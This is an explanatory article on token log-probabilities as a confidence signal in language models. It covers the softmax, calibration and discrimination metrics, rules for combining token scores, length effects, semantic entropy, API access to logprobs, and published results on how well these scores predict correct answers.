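# Token log-probabilities as a confidence signal in language models, and why average and per-item results can disagree

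## What is a token log-probability, and what would make it a good measure of confidence?

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of those probabilities. The model already computes these probabilities to generate text, so developers and researchers often use them as a measure of its confidence in an answer. They would treat an answer with a probability of 95% as probably right and check one with a probability of 40%.

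Together AI, a company that hosts models for developers, describes a typical use in its guide *Log probabilities*. A small, cheap model labels an email "work", "personal", "spam" or "other". The program converts the label's logprob into a probability and can send the email to a larger model if that probability is below 0.85. The small model labels a plain meeting request "work" with a probability of about 0.99, while the probability for ambiguous emails is often between 0.5 and 0.7.

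Researchers have to test whether such a score can be trusted, and the result can depend on how they group their data. A score may separate right answers from wrong ones quite well across thousands of questions but be no help in telling right attempts from wrong ones at any single question.

### From logits to probabilities

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It averages about four characters, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. Given the text so far, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its fixed vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may always pick the most probable token ("greedy decoding") or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls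 how random the draw is.

The step from logits to probabilities uses a function called the softmax. Write L(y) for the logit of token y after some text x. Then

P(y | x) = exp(L(y)) / Σ exp(L(z)),

where the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Only differences between logits matter: adding 10 to all of them leaves every probability where it was. For that reason a logit on its own is hard to read as confidence.

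A multiple-choice question makes the arithmetic short. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, put thousands of such questions to 14 chat models. One of them is about the way nitrogen gets directly from the atmosphere back into the lithosphere, the Earth's rocky outer layer. Suppose a model has read the question and the instruction to reply with a letter, and suppose its logits for the four letters are the ones below. (The logits are invented; the options are real.)

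| Option | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. lightning | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.831 | −0.185 |
| B. cellular respiration | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.041 | −3.185 |
| C. air pollution | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.112 | −2.185 |
| D. condensation | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.015 | −4.185 |

The exponentials add up to 178.6, so the top option's probability is 148.4 divided by 178.6, or 0.831. The largest probability at the answer position is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Here the top option is also the correct one, but the calculation doesn't use the answer key. If the logits of A and C were swapped, the model would give the wrong answer with the same MSP of 0.831.

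Unlike the one in the table, a real softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so a model that might begin its reply with "The" has less probability left for the letters. Because the answer may come later in the reply, researchers have to decide where to look for it. Plaut and colleagues searched each reply for the first "A.", "B." and so on, and recorded the MSP at that token. If there was none, they looked for a bare letter or the text of an option. If they still found nothing, they set the score to zero and marked the answer wrong. Most of the models nearly always replied in the right format, and the details of the search had little effect on the results.

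Logarithms make the probability of a passage easier to compute. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it, and it shrinks very fast as the passage gets longer. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a long enough passage gives a number too small for a computer's ordinary arithmetic. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, in this case 100 × −0.693, or −69.3. A logprob of 0 means certainty, −0.105 means 90%, −0.693 means 50% and −4.605 means 1%. The exponential function converts a logprob back into a probability. In an example from Together AI's guide, a reply opens with "New" at a logprob of −0.396, or 67%, followed by " York" at −0.000002, or about 99.9998%. There are several competing ways to combine token logprobs into one score for a whole answer.

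### What the number is a probability of

The reply in the last example answered a question about things to do in New York. After "New", the token " York" was almost certain to come next, but its high probability has no bearing on whether the advice that followed was any good. A token probability is the probability of a piece of text given the text before it, which can differ from the probability that a claim is true in several ways.

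The probability of a single answer string can understate a model's confidence in a claim, because the same claim can be worded in several ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that the same answer can appear as "Washington" or as "George Washington, the first US president". Suppose a model gives 0.50 to the first, 0.30 to "George Washington" and 0.15 to the longest version. Its probability for the claim is then 0.95, but the most likely string has only 0.50. Lettered options solve this problem, because the single token "B" stands for every wording of the claim. Kadavath and colleagues regard it as crucial that the model is given the options before it answers, and would not expect calibrated probabilities otherwise.

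Even the probability of a single word can be misleading, though. In a test from Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and takes one, and the model has to supply its colour. The chance of red is 99 in 197, or just over 50%, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

A figure of 99.7% may reflect a strong habit of phrasing and have very little to do with the marbles. GPT-4o's answer is still defensible, because the prompt is a story to finish, with no request for odds, and a story about one marble has to name one colour. Kensho considers whether the colours might even out over many rewordings, but its tests on a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, count against this. The researchers wrote 100 problems for each ordered pair of colours, half with more marbles of the first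 colour and half with more of the second. When purple was named before white, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on purple every time, whatever the numbers. When white was named first, it gave the higher probability to the more numerous colour in 99 cases out of 100. The order of the two colour names therefore determined whether the counts affected the probability.

How well a token's probability measures confidence depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probability for a token is roughly an estimate of how often that token comes next in similar passages. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models are known to estimate this well on text like their training data. But how often a claim appears in text can differ from how likely it is to be true. If 80% of the pages that discuss a question repeat a myth, a perfect text predictor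 gives the myth 80%. A post-trained model is a base model that has also had instruction tuning (more training, on examples of good replies) or reinforcement learning (training that makes highly rated replies more likely). Post-training shifts probability towards the replies that trainers want, so the probabilities match frequencies in text less closely and are often less accurate as measures of confidence.

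The score could still be a good measure of confidence. A number can track something it doesn't measure directly, as the length of a column of liquid in a thermometer tracks temperature. The literature uses two standards to judge whether the score tracks confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% are right. A calibrated score needs no further interpretation. Plaut and colleagues point out that a system that answers only when a calibrated MSP is above 0.95 will be wrong on at most 5% of the questions it answers, and can be set up without labelled examples.

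The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

with n_b answers in bin b and N answers in all. Zero is perfect. Plaut and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues both use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, which makes the ECE a plain average of ten gaps.

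Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the score's numerical level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For every possible cut-off, the curve shows the share of correct answers and the share of incorrect answers that score above it. The area under it is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two incorrect ones score 0.70 and 0.40. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.60 against 0.70), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In Plaut and colleagues' experiments, each model answered a question once per prompt, so the two answers in a pair belong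 to different questions, one of which may be easier than the other.

A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. In the first case, an illustration from Plaut and colleagues, it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but the calibration is bad because answers at 0.9 are always right and answers at 0.8 are always wrong. With one bin for each value, the ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. Putting all the answers into one bin lowers the ECE to 0.17 without any change in the model. Average confidence is then compared with overall accuracy, 0.87 against 0.70, so the shortfall on right answers cancels part of the excess on wrong ones.

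In the second case, the model gives every answer 0.7, its average accuracy. Calibration is perfect, with an ECE of 0. But every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help someone decide which 300 answers to throw out.

Only the first model's failure can be fixed by relabelling. A few labelled examples would show that 0.9 means "right" and 0.8 means "wrong", and reading the values that way would make its calibration perfect as well. Relabelling can't help the second model, because it gives every answer the same value. Kadavath and colleagues also report the Brier score, which combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.199 and the second 0.210, so the two look almost the same on this measure even though they fail in different ways.

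### Who can read the numbers

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can read every logit at every step. Hosting companies such as Together AI also return logprobs for open models on request. In its example, Together AI first turns off the model's reasoning, and it warns in its guide that a score of 0.7 from one model family does not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

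Commercial interfaces have always shown less. OpenAI's returned probabilities for GPT-4 Turbo but no logits, so Plaut and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's models out of their raw-logit tests. Commercial interfaces usually returned the logprobs of the chosen token and a few top alternatives. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirmed that requesting the top 20 worked with GPT-4.1 nano. In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced a similar feature for Gemini, with up to 20 alternatives.

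Much of that access has since gone. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists logprobs among the unsupported parameters for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and tells developers to omit them. Support varied among the models in between. Kensho found that most of the GPT-5 series and OpenAI's earlier "o" reasoning models did not return logprobs, and that GPT-5.1 and 5.2 returned them only with reasoning effort set to "none". Developers in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got the chosen token's logprob from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but some of the later models returned a server error when developers requested two.

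Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for sending Claude models requests in OpenAI's format, lists the logprobs setting as "ignored" and the returned field as always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer posting as J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash also returned no log-probabilities, although 2.5 Flash still did. The reply on Google's forum was that this was intended for all 3.X models. Since September 18, 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models to existing users.

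Kensho attributes part of the withdrawal to reasoning models, which write a long chain of hidden tokens before they answer. To provide logprobs, the companies would have to expose some of that text or return logprobs for the final answer alone. Logprobs for the final answer would be less informative than they seem, because once the hidden text has settled on A, the letter A is predictable in much the same way that " York" is after "New". A developer who wants a confidence figure from GPT-6.2 has to ask the model to state one (verbal confidence) or ask the question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

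## How are the probabilities of many tokens turned into one score?

An interface that returns logprobs gives one for every token, and most answers have more than one token, so a confidence score for a whole answer requires a rule for combining them. Suppose a model answers a question with a four-token name, and the tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 (invented numbers). Several names were possible at the first token, but the rest of the name was almost certain once that token was chosen. The answer's score depends on the rule. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.47, while taking their arithmetic mean gives 0.86.

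### The main rules

Here, p_t is the probability of the answer's t-th token, given the question and the tokens before it, and T is the number of tokens in the answer.

| Rule | Formula | Score for the name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | exp(Σ ln p_t), the product of all p_t | 0.47 | How likely the model is to write exactly this string |
| Geometric mean | exp((1/T) Σ ln p_t) | 0.83 | The constant probability per token that would give the same product |
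| Arithmetic mean | (1/T) Σ p_t | 0.86 | The average probability of a token in the answer |
| Lowest token | min p_t | 0.50 | How uncertain the least certain step was |
| First token | p_1 | 0.50 | How likely the answer was to begin this way |

The four logprobs are −0.693, −0.020, −0.010 and −0.030, which add up to −0.754. The exponential of that sum is 0.47. Dividing the sum by four gives the mean logprob, −0.188, and its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.83. Many papers report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean (1.21 for the name). Higher perplexity means lower confidence, so it ranks answers in the reverse order of the geometric mean and separates right answers from wrong ones equally well.

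Of the scores that cover the whole name, only the sequence probability gives the probability that the model generates that name. If the model sampled tokens from its unaltered distribution, it would begin its answer with the name about 47 times in 100. The two means also lie between 0 and 1, but a mean of 0.83 can't be read as an 83% chance of anything unless it has been checked against data.

The lowest-token rule suits answers that a single wrong token would make incorrect. It gives the same score as the first-token rule for the name because the uncertain token came first. In a date such as "14 March 1879", the uncertain token may be in the year, where a first-token score would miss it. First-token scores work best when one token determines the whole answer, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test.

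Token probabilities depend on how the software splits words into tokens. The LessWrong post *shorter tokens are more likely* gives an example in which Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles and Cathryn are equally likely to speak next. If each name is one token, each gets 20%. If the first letter is a separate token, "B" gets 40%, even though Bob and Blake are still only 20% likely each.

All five rules ignore the tokens that the model didn't write. Entropy takes them into account. At position t it is

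H_t = −Σ p(z) ln p(z),

where the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary, and the mean token entropy is the average of H_t over the answer. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The first token of the name had a probability of 0.50. If the other half belonged to a single rival, the entropy at that position would be 0.69. If 50 rivals shared it equally, the entropy would be 2.65.

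Predictable tokens can raise any kind of average and hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose the model puts the name in a sentence, adding 16 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. The geometric mean rises from 0.83 to 0.96, though the probabilities of the name's tokens haven't changed. The sequence probability falls from 0.47 to 0.40, and the lowest token probability stays at 0.50. Digits and punctuation can also raise the average, because models tend to assign them higher probabilities.

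Researchers can avoid most of this by scoring only the answer span, the tokens that state the answer. They can search the reply for the span or ask for a reply with very little else in it. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 uncertainty scores, uses a prompt that asks for one short sentence with no introduction or explanation.

Where there is a fixed list of possible answers, researchers often rescale the scores so that they add up to 1 over the list. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests models on altered French inputs, does this with the mean logprob s(y) of each candidate answer y:

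P(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(k)),

with the sum running over the candidates k. Rescaling can change a score considerably. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.45, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.40 goes to openings such as "The". Rescaled over the four letters, A goes from 0.45 to 0.75. The new figure is the model's preference for A over the other options, and it can be high even if the model gives very little probability to any of them.

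### Long answers

Each extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower scores. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a sequence probability of 0.60, and forty give 0.13.

Even a length difference of about half a token can affect how strongly a model appears to prefer one answer over another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, a single consistent false rule produced all the wrong solutions, which were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct ones. The smallest model gave the correct solution only 43.5% of the probability that the two shared. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the correct one got 46.7%,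 so length accounted for about half of the apparent preference for the wrong solution.

Single words can have the same problem. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested models on pairs such as "admire", which is one token, and "admires", which is two. For each two-token verb, they added the logprobs of its two tokens, and they analysed these verbs separately.

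Dividing a sequence's total log-probability by its length can overcorrect for length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) fitted straight lines to uncertainty scores against output length. For German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uncertainty based on the sequence probability rose with length, with a slope of 0.445 on normalised scales. Perplexity and mean entropy, which average over tokens to remove length effects, fell with length, with slopes of −0.076 and −0.113. This is probably because later tokens have more context before them and are easier to predict. The translations were about equally good at every length; the slope for one standard quality measure was −0.027, which was not statistically significant.

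Vashurin and colleagues correct the scores by fitting such a line to a set of outputs and subtracting its prediction from each score. They evaluate the correction with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much average quality rises as a system discards the outputs with the most uncertain scores. Discarding outputs in random order gives a PRR of 0, and discarding them in perfect order, worst first, gives 1. On translation, with the same quality measure, the correction raised the PRR by an average of 0.09 for sequence probability, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean entropy.

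In arithmetic, though, an answer's length helps predict whether it is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell as answers got longer, probably because harder problems need more steps. Vashurin and colleagues therefore used labelled examples to estimate how quality changes with length, and added that trend back into the corrected score. This raised the PRR by 0.09 for perplexity but did not change it for sequence probability, which already penalised long answers. *TokUR* (2025) similarly reports that, on three sets of maths problems, dividing the summed logprob by length made it worse at detecting wrong solutions. A score based only on length, with shorter answers rated higher, was competitive with the other methods.

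Whether to normalise therefore depends on whether long answers are worse in the task, and on how long the answers are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) combines token probabilities with a measure of how much sampled answers differ. Normalising the probabilities made little difference for short answers about images, but in long-form generation the normalised version did better than every other method compared.

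For short factual answers, *Why Don't You Know?* has the cleanest comparison, because it applies every score to the same outputs. Five models answered 539 questions that each had a single correct answer, and GPT-5 graded the replies. These are the AUROCs for three token-based scores, together with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning:

| Model | Sequence probability | Perplexity (mean logprob) | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy |
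|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.781 | 0.807 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.778 | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.804 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.767 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.847 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 | 0.727 | 0.742 | 0.731 |

The sequence probability does better than the mean logprob on three of the five models, by as much as 0.044 on Llama-3.1-8B, and worse by 0.005 on the other two. Those two differences are too small to mean much, partly because GPT-4.1, one of the two, got only 28 questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the longest answers and Qwen the shortest. That would fit the idea that the sequence probability does better because a longer answer has more places to go wrong, but five models are too few to settle it.

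Each model answered each question once, so the table compares answers to different questions. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) found that sequence probability often predicts correctness across different questions but predicts it poorly among repeated answers to the same prompt.

### Several strings for one answer

A sequence probability applies to one specific string, not to the claim the string expresses. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore treats next-token calibration as meaningful when the entire response is a single token, as in true-or-false questions.

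Small variations in how an answer is written are easy to handle by adding their probabilities, because the model can write only one of them at a given position. If a model gives "Yes" 0.48, "yes" 0.22 and "YES" 0.05, the probabilities add up to 0.75 for a positive answer.

Nobody can list every wording of a longer answer, so researchers sample several answers and group them by meaning. To compute semantic entropy, they put two answers in the same group if a language-inference model judges that each implies the other. They then add up the probabilities of the strings in each group and calculate

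−Σ (n_k / M) ln P_k,

where n_k of the M samples fall into group k and P_k is the group's total probability. In the earlier example, three wordings of "George Washington" had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. Suppose "John Adams" has the remaining 0.05 and the samples come out in those proportions. If every string counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.14. With the three wordings in one group it drops to 0.20.

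Multiple-choice tests also have this problem when researchers score the text of each option instead of its letter. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so that both would have the same knowledge. The smallest English and Spanish models scored almost the same, 33.1% and 33.2%, when they had to write out answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But when the researchers picked the option with the highest summed logprob, the English model scored 5.3 points higher. Dividing by the number of characters widened the gap to 5.9 points, and dividing by the number of tokens widened it to 8.0. Subtracting the logprob each option has without the question, which corrects for phrases that are common anyway, still left a gap of 4.4 points.

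The wording of the options strongly affected accuracy. Replacing only the correct answer with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised the smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Janeiro and colleagues therefore give every option up to six wordings and score it by its most probable wording. This reduced a false gap between equally knowledgeable models from more than 2 points to less than 1.

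Janeiro and colleagues take the maximum over each option's paraphrases to test whether the model assigns a high probability to at least one wording of the fact. A sum would be closer to the probability of the claim itself, but it would also depend on how many paraphrases they found for each option. Janeiro and colleagues also cite Molfese and colleagues, who found that scoring the first token, scoring the option's full text and reading the written answer can give accuracies more than ten points apart on the same benchmark.

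Splitting probability among many wrong answers can also make a model look better than it is. In another of Krestnikov's experiments, the errors were random, and each problem had an average of 12 possible wrong solutions, only one of which was in the training data. A model that can't recall which error it saw will spread probability over many of them, so any single error looks unlikely. In the largest of these models, the correct solution had 77.6% of the probability when compared with only the error from the training data, but 59.0% when compared with all the possible errors together. The first comparison therefore put it three times as far above 50%.

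Grouping by meaning doesn't help when a question has several different right answers. If a model splits its probability evenly among N of them, each has a sequence probability of 1/N and an uncertainty of ln N, however well the model knows the subject. *Why Don't You Know?* tests this with questions that ask, for example, for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Llama-3.3-70B was nearly as accurate on these as on single-answer questions (84.6% against 88.5%), but the AUROC of its sequence probability fell from 0.812 to 0.632, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.847 to 0.648.

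The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed, going from 0.796 to 0.789 on sequence probability. A possible explanation in the paper is that small models have often learned only one of the valid answers and keep giving it.

### What the interface leaves out

Commercial interfaces that return alternative tokens have usually returned at most 20 for each position, out of a vocabulary that can exceed 200,000. This limit doesn't affect the sum, the means or the lowest logprob, because the interface still returns the logprob of each token the model wrote. It can affect entropy and any score rescaled over a list of options.

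For multiple-choice questions, truncating the output to the top tokens has a tiny effect. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* compares calibration with full and truncated output from models run without a commercial interface. On questions with four options, truncation changed the ECE by at most 0.00006. The study used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 fixed in advance, which is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference. The effect is small because the missing probability of the answer letters limits the error in a rescaled score, and a letter outside the top tokens has almost no probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts, where a limit of 20 tokens changed the AUROC by at most 0.000092.

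Some answer letters go missing when a question has many options. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used a window of 200 tokens and found all the answer letters in only 78.6% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. The missing letters had negligible probability, and rescaling the probabilities over the list of options mattered more than the cut-off.

When a possible answer is missing from the returned list of logprobs, analysts have to assign it a value, and the choice seems to matter little. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses digit ratings, gives a missing digit the smallest logprob on the list. Giving it practically zero probability instead changed the final measures by less than 0.004.

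Missing probability is a bigger problem in open-ended text. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) measured it in 140 completions and found that showing only the top 20 tokens hid more than 1% of the probability for about one token in five. The usual fix is to rescale the visible probabilities so that they add up to 1 and compute the entropy from those. *HALT* (2026) does this and justifies it with a test on 12 models, in which the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability.

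The fix fails when the probability is widely spread, which is also when entropy would be most useful. In the earlier example, where the most likely token has probability 0.50 and 50 alternatives share the rest equally, the top 20 tokens hold only 69% of the probability, and the entropy computed from them is 1.40 instead of the true 2.65.

The choice of rule affects calibration much more than truncation does. In *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, switching between rules changed the ECE by 0.15 to 0.29 on answers of several tokens. According to Sneiderman, the rules compared were the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean, the lowest token probability, the sequence probability and the first token's probability. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because an answer's sequence probability is never higher than its lowest token probability, which is never higher than the geometric mean,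 which is never higher than the arithmetic mean. A cut-off chosen for one rule therefore can't be reused for another. For example, a system that accepts answers scoring above 0.85 would accept the four-token name on its arithmetic mean but reject it on any of the other four scores.

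## Do correct answers get higher token probabilities than wrong ones?

On average they do, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the model and the questions. For multiple-choice tests, the usual reference point is still Plaut and colleagues. In 2024 they put up to 6,000 questions from each of five datasets to 14 chat models, in two wordings, and collected almost 600,000 replies. The datasets were ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues), MMLU (academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (sentences with a blank that one of two names should fill). They then calculated how well the MSP at the answer letter ranked correct answers above wrong ones. These are the averages for nine of the models:

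| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

An AUROC of 0.518 is barely better than chance. At 0.855, a correct answer has a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) than a wrong one in about six pairs out of seven. Across all 14 models, more accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (correlation 0.83), but there were large exceptions. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, yet the MSP predicted GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors far better. For the ten most accurate models, the MSP separated correct from wrong answers better than chance in 99 of 100 tests at a strict significance level. With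 thousands of questions, even a weak effect is significant, and SOLAR's results were significant in nine of its ten tests.

Calibration didn't improve with accuracy in the same way. Most of the models were overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.47). Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, since a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly −0.67 to 0.36. The same approximation gives about 0.54 to 0.94 for the correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which is therefore much better supported.

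Plaut and colleagues computed an AUROC for each dataset and averaged the results, because a single AUROC over all the questions would have given too little weight to small datasets such as TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions. Computing them separately also kept differences between datasets out of the score. In a pooled AUROC, about three in four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer would have come from two different datasets, and a model could have scored well just by being more confident on the easier one.

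WinoGrande had the lowest average AUROC, 0.579, against 0.666 to 0.719 on the other four datasets, although the models answered it about as accurately as the rest. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.777 on it. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's sentences are built to mislead. In one, Neil tells Craig that he has to look after the child today because one of them did it last time, and the model has to say which one did.

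### Free-text answers and repeated sampling

Those models are now several generations old, and most applications need more than a letter. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested short free-text answers from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. They scored each answer by the entropy H at its first meaningful token:

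confidence = 1 − H / ln 100,

where H covers the 100 most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if 100 tokens share it equally. A first token with a probability of 0.50 and a single rival scores 0.85. With 50 equal rivals it scores 0.42.

Gabriel and Wang also sampled ten more answers to each question and counted how many matched the original in meaning and how many matched it in wording. They then asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

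| Dataset | Accuracy | First-token score | Same meaning | Same wording | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 24% | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | 59% | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.695 |
| Average | 42% | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.700 |

The first-token score was reliably better than agreement in meaning in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the other three, the difference could have been noise, so Gabriel and Wang describe the methods as matched. The first-token score needs one generated answer, while measuring agreement in meaning needs eleven.

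The two methods give similar results because samples are drawn from the distribution that the token probabilities describe. An answer with a probability of 0.7 should appear in about seven of ten samples. The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021.

In the single-answer comparison from *Why Don't You Know?*, semantic entropy likewise never scored more than 0.035 above the sequence probability. Semantic density weights the probabilities of sampled answers by how close their meaning is to that of the answer given. It did better than the sequence probability on Llama-3.1-8B (0.872 against 0.796) and Llama-3.3-70B (0.882 against 0.812), but slightly worse on Qwen-2.5-14B.

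Plaut and colleagues expected token probabilities to predict correctness better as models became more capable. Later evidence is mixed. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the five models in *Why Don't You Know?*, at 94.8%, but had the lowest AUROC for sequence probability, at 0.722 (based on only 28 errors). In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-4.1-mini to the full GPT-4.1 on three of four question sets, including NQ, where it fell from 0.706 to 0.691 to 0.646. Gabriel and Wang's models were much less accurate on PopQA than on TriviaQA, but their wrong answers were easier to detect on PopQA.

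A plausible explanation is that token probabilities can be used to detect wrong guesses but not falsehoods the model has learned. A model that has learned few of the answers makes many low-probability guesses. As it learns more, it may answer those questions correctly, and a larger share of its remaining errors will have high probability. The very weak models in Plaut and colleagues' study had a different problem, since a model that can barely do the task has learned little for its probabilities to reflect.

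The results are also less encouraging outside trivia. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4.1-mini) on seven datasets, which included questions on finance and law, photographs of handwritten cheques and summaries of invented financial documents. Their token-based score, TopK, is calculated from ten sampled responses. It adds the average entropy over the top few tokens to the variance of the mean logprob across responses. (For GPT-5.4 it used only the variance, because the interface returned one token per position.) The AUROC of TopK ranged across datasets from 0.451 to 0.747 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.560 to 0.812 for GPT-5.4.

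Standard semantic entropy did worse than TopK on six of the seven datasets for GPT-4.1-mini and on all seven for GPT-5.4, often with an AUROC close to 0.5. For between 39% and 99% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, all ten responses ended up in a single group, which gives an entropy of zero. Part of the problem was the grouping method. Pawar and colleagues grouped responses whose numerical representations were similar enough, and two answers that differ by one digit can easily pass that test. Using the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups captured differences between responses that the groups had hidden, and it raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.492 to 0.750 on the financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on the cheques.

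No method was best in every case. Classifiers trained on both token probabilities and differences in meaning ranked first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and on every dataset the top method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method.

All of these AUROCs compare answers to different questions, not repeated answers to the same one.

### Asking the model instead

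Small models are poor at rating their own answers. In Gabriel and Wang's tests, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.700, well below the first-token score. On the single-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, stated confidence scored lower than sequence probability on Llama-3.1-8B (0.691 against 0.796) and Gemma-3-12B (0.723 against 0.778), but slightly higher on Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. It scored much higher on GPT-4.1 (0.921 against 0.722).

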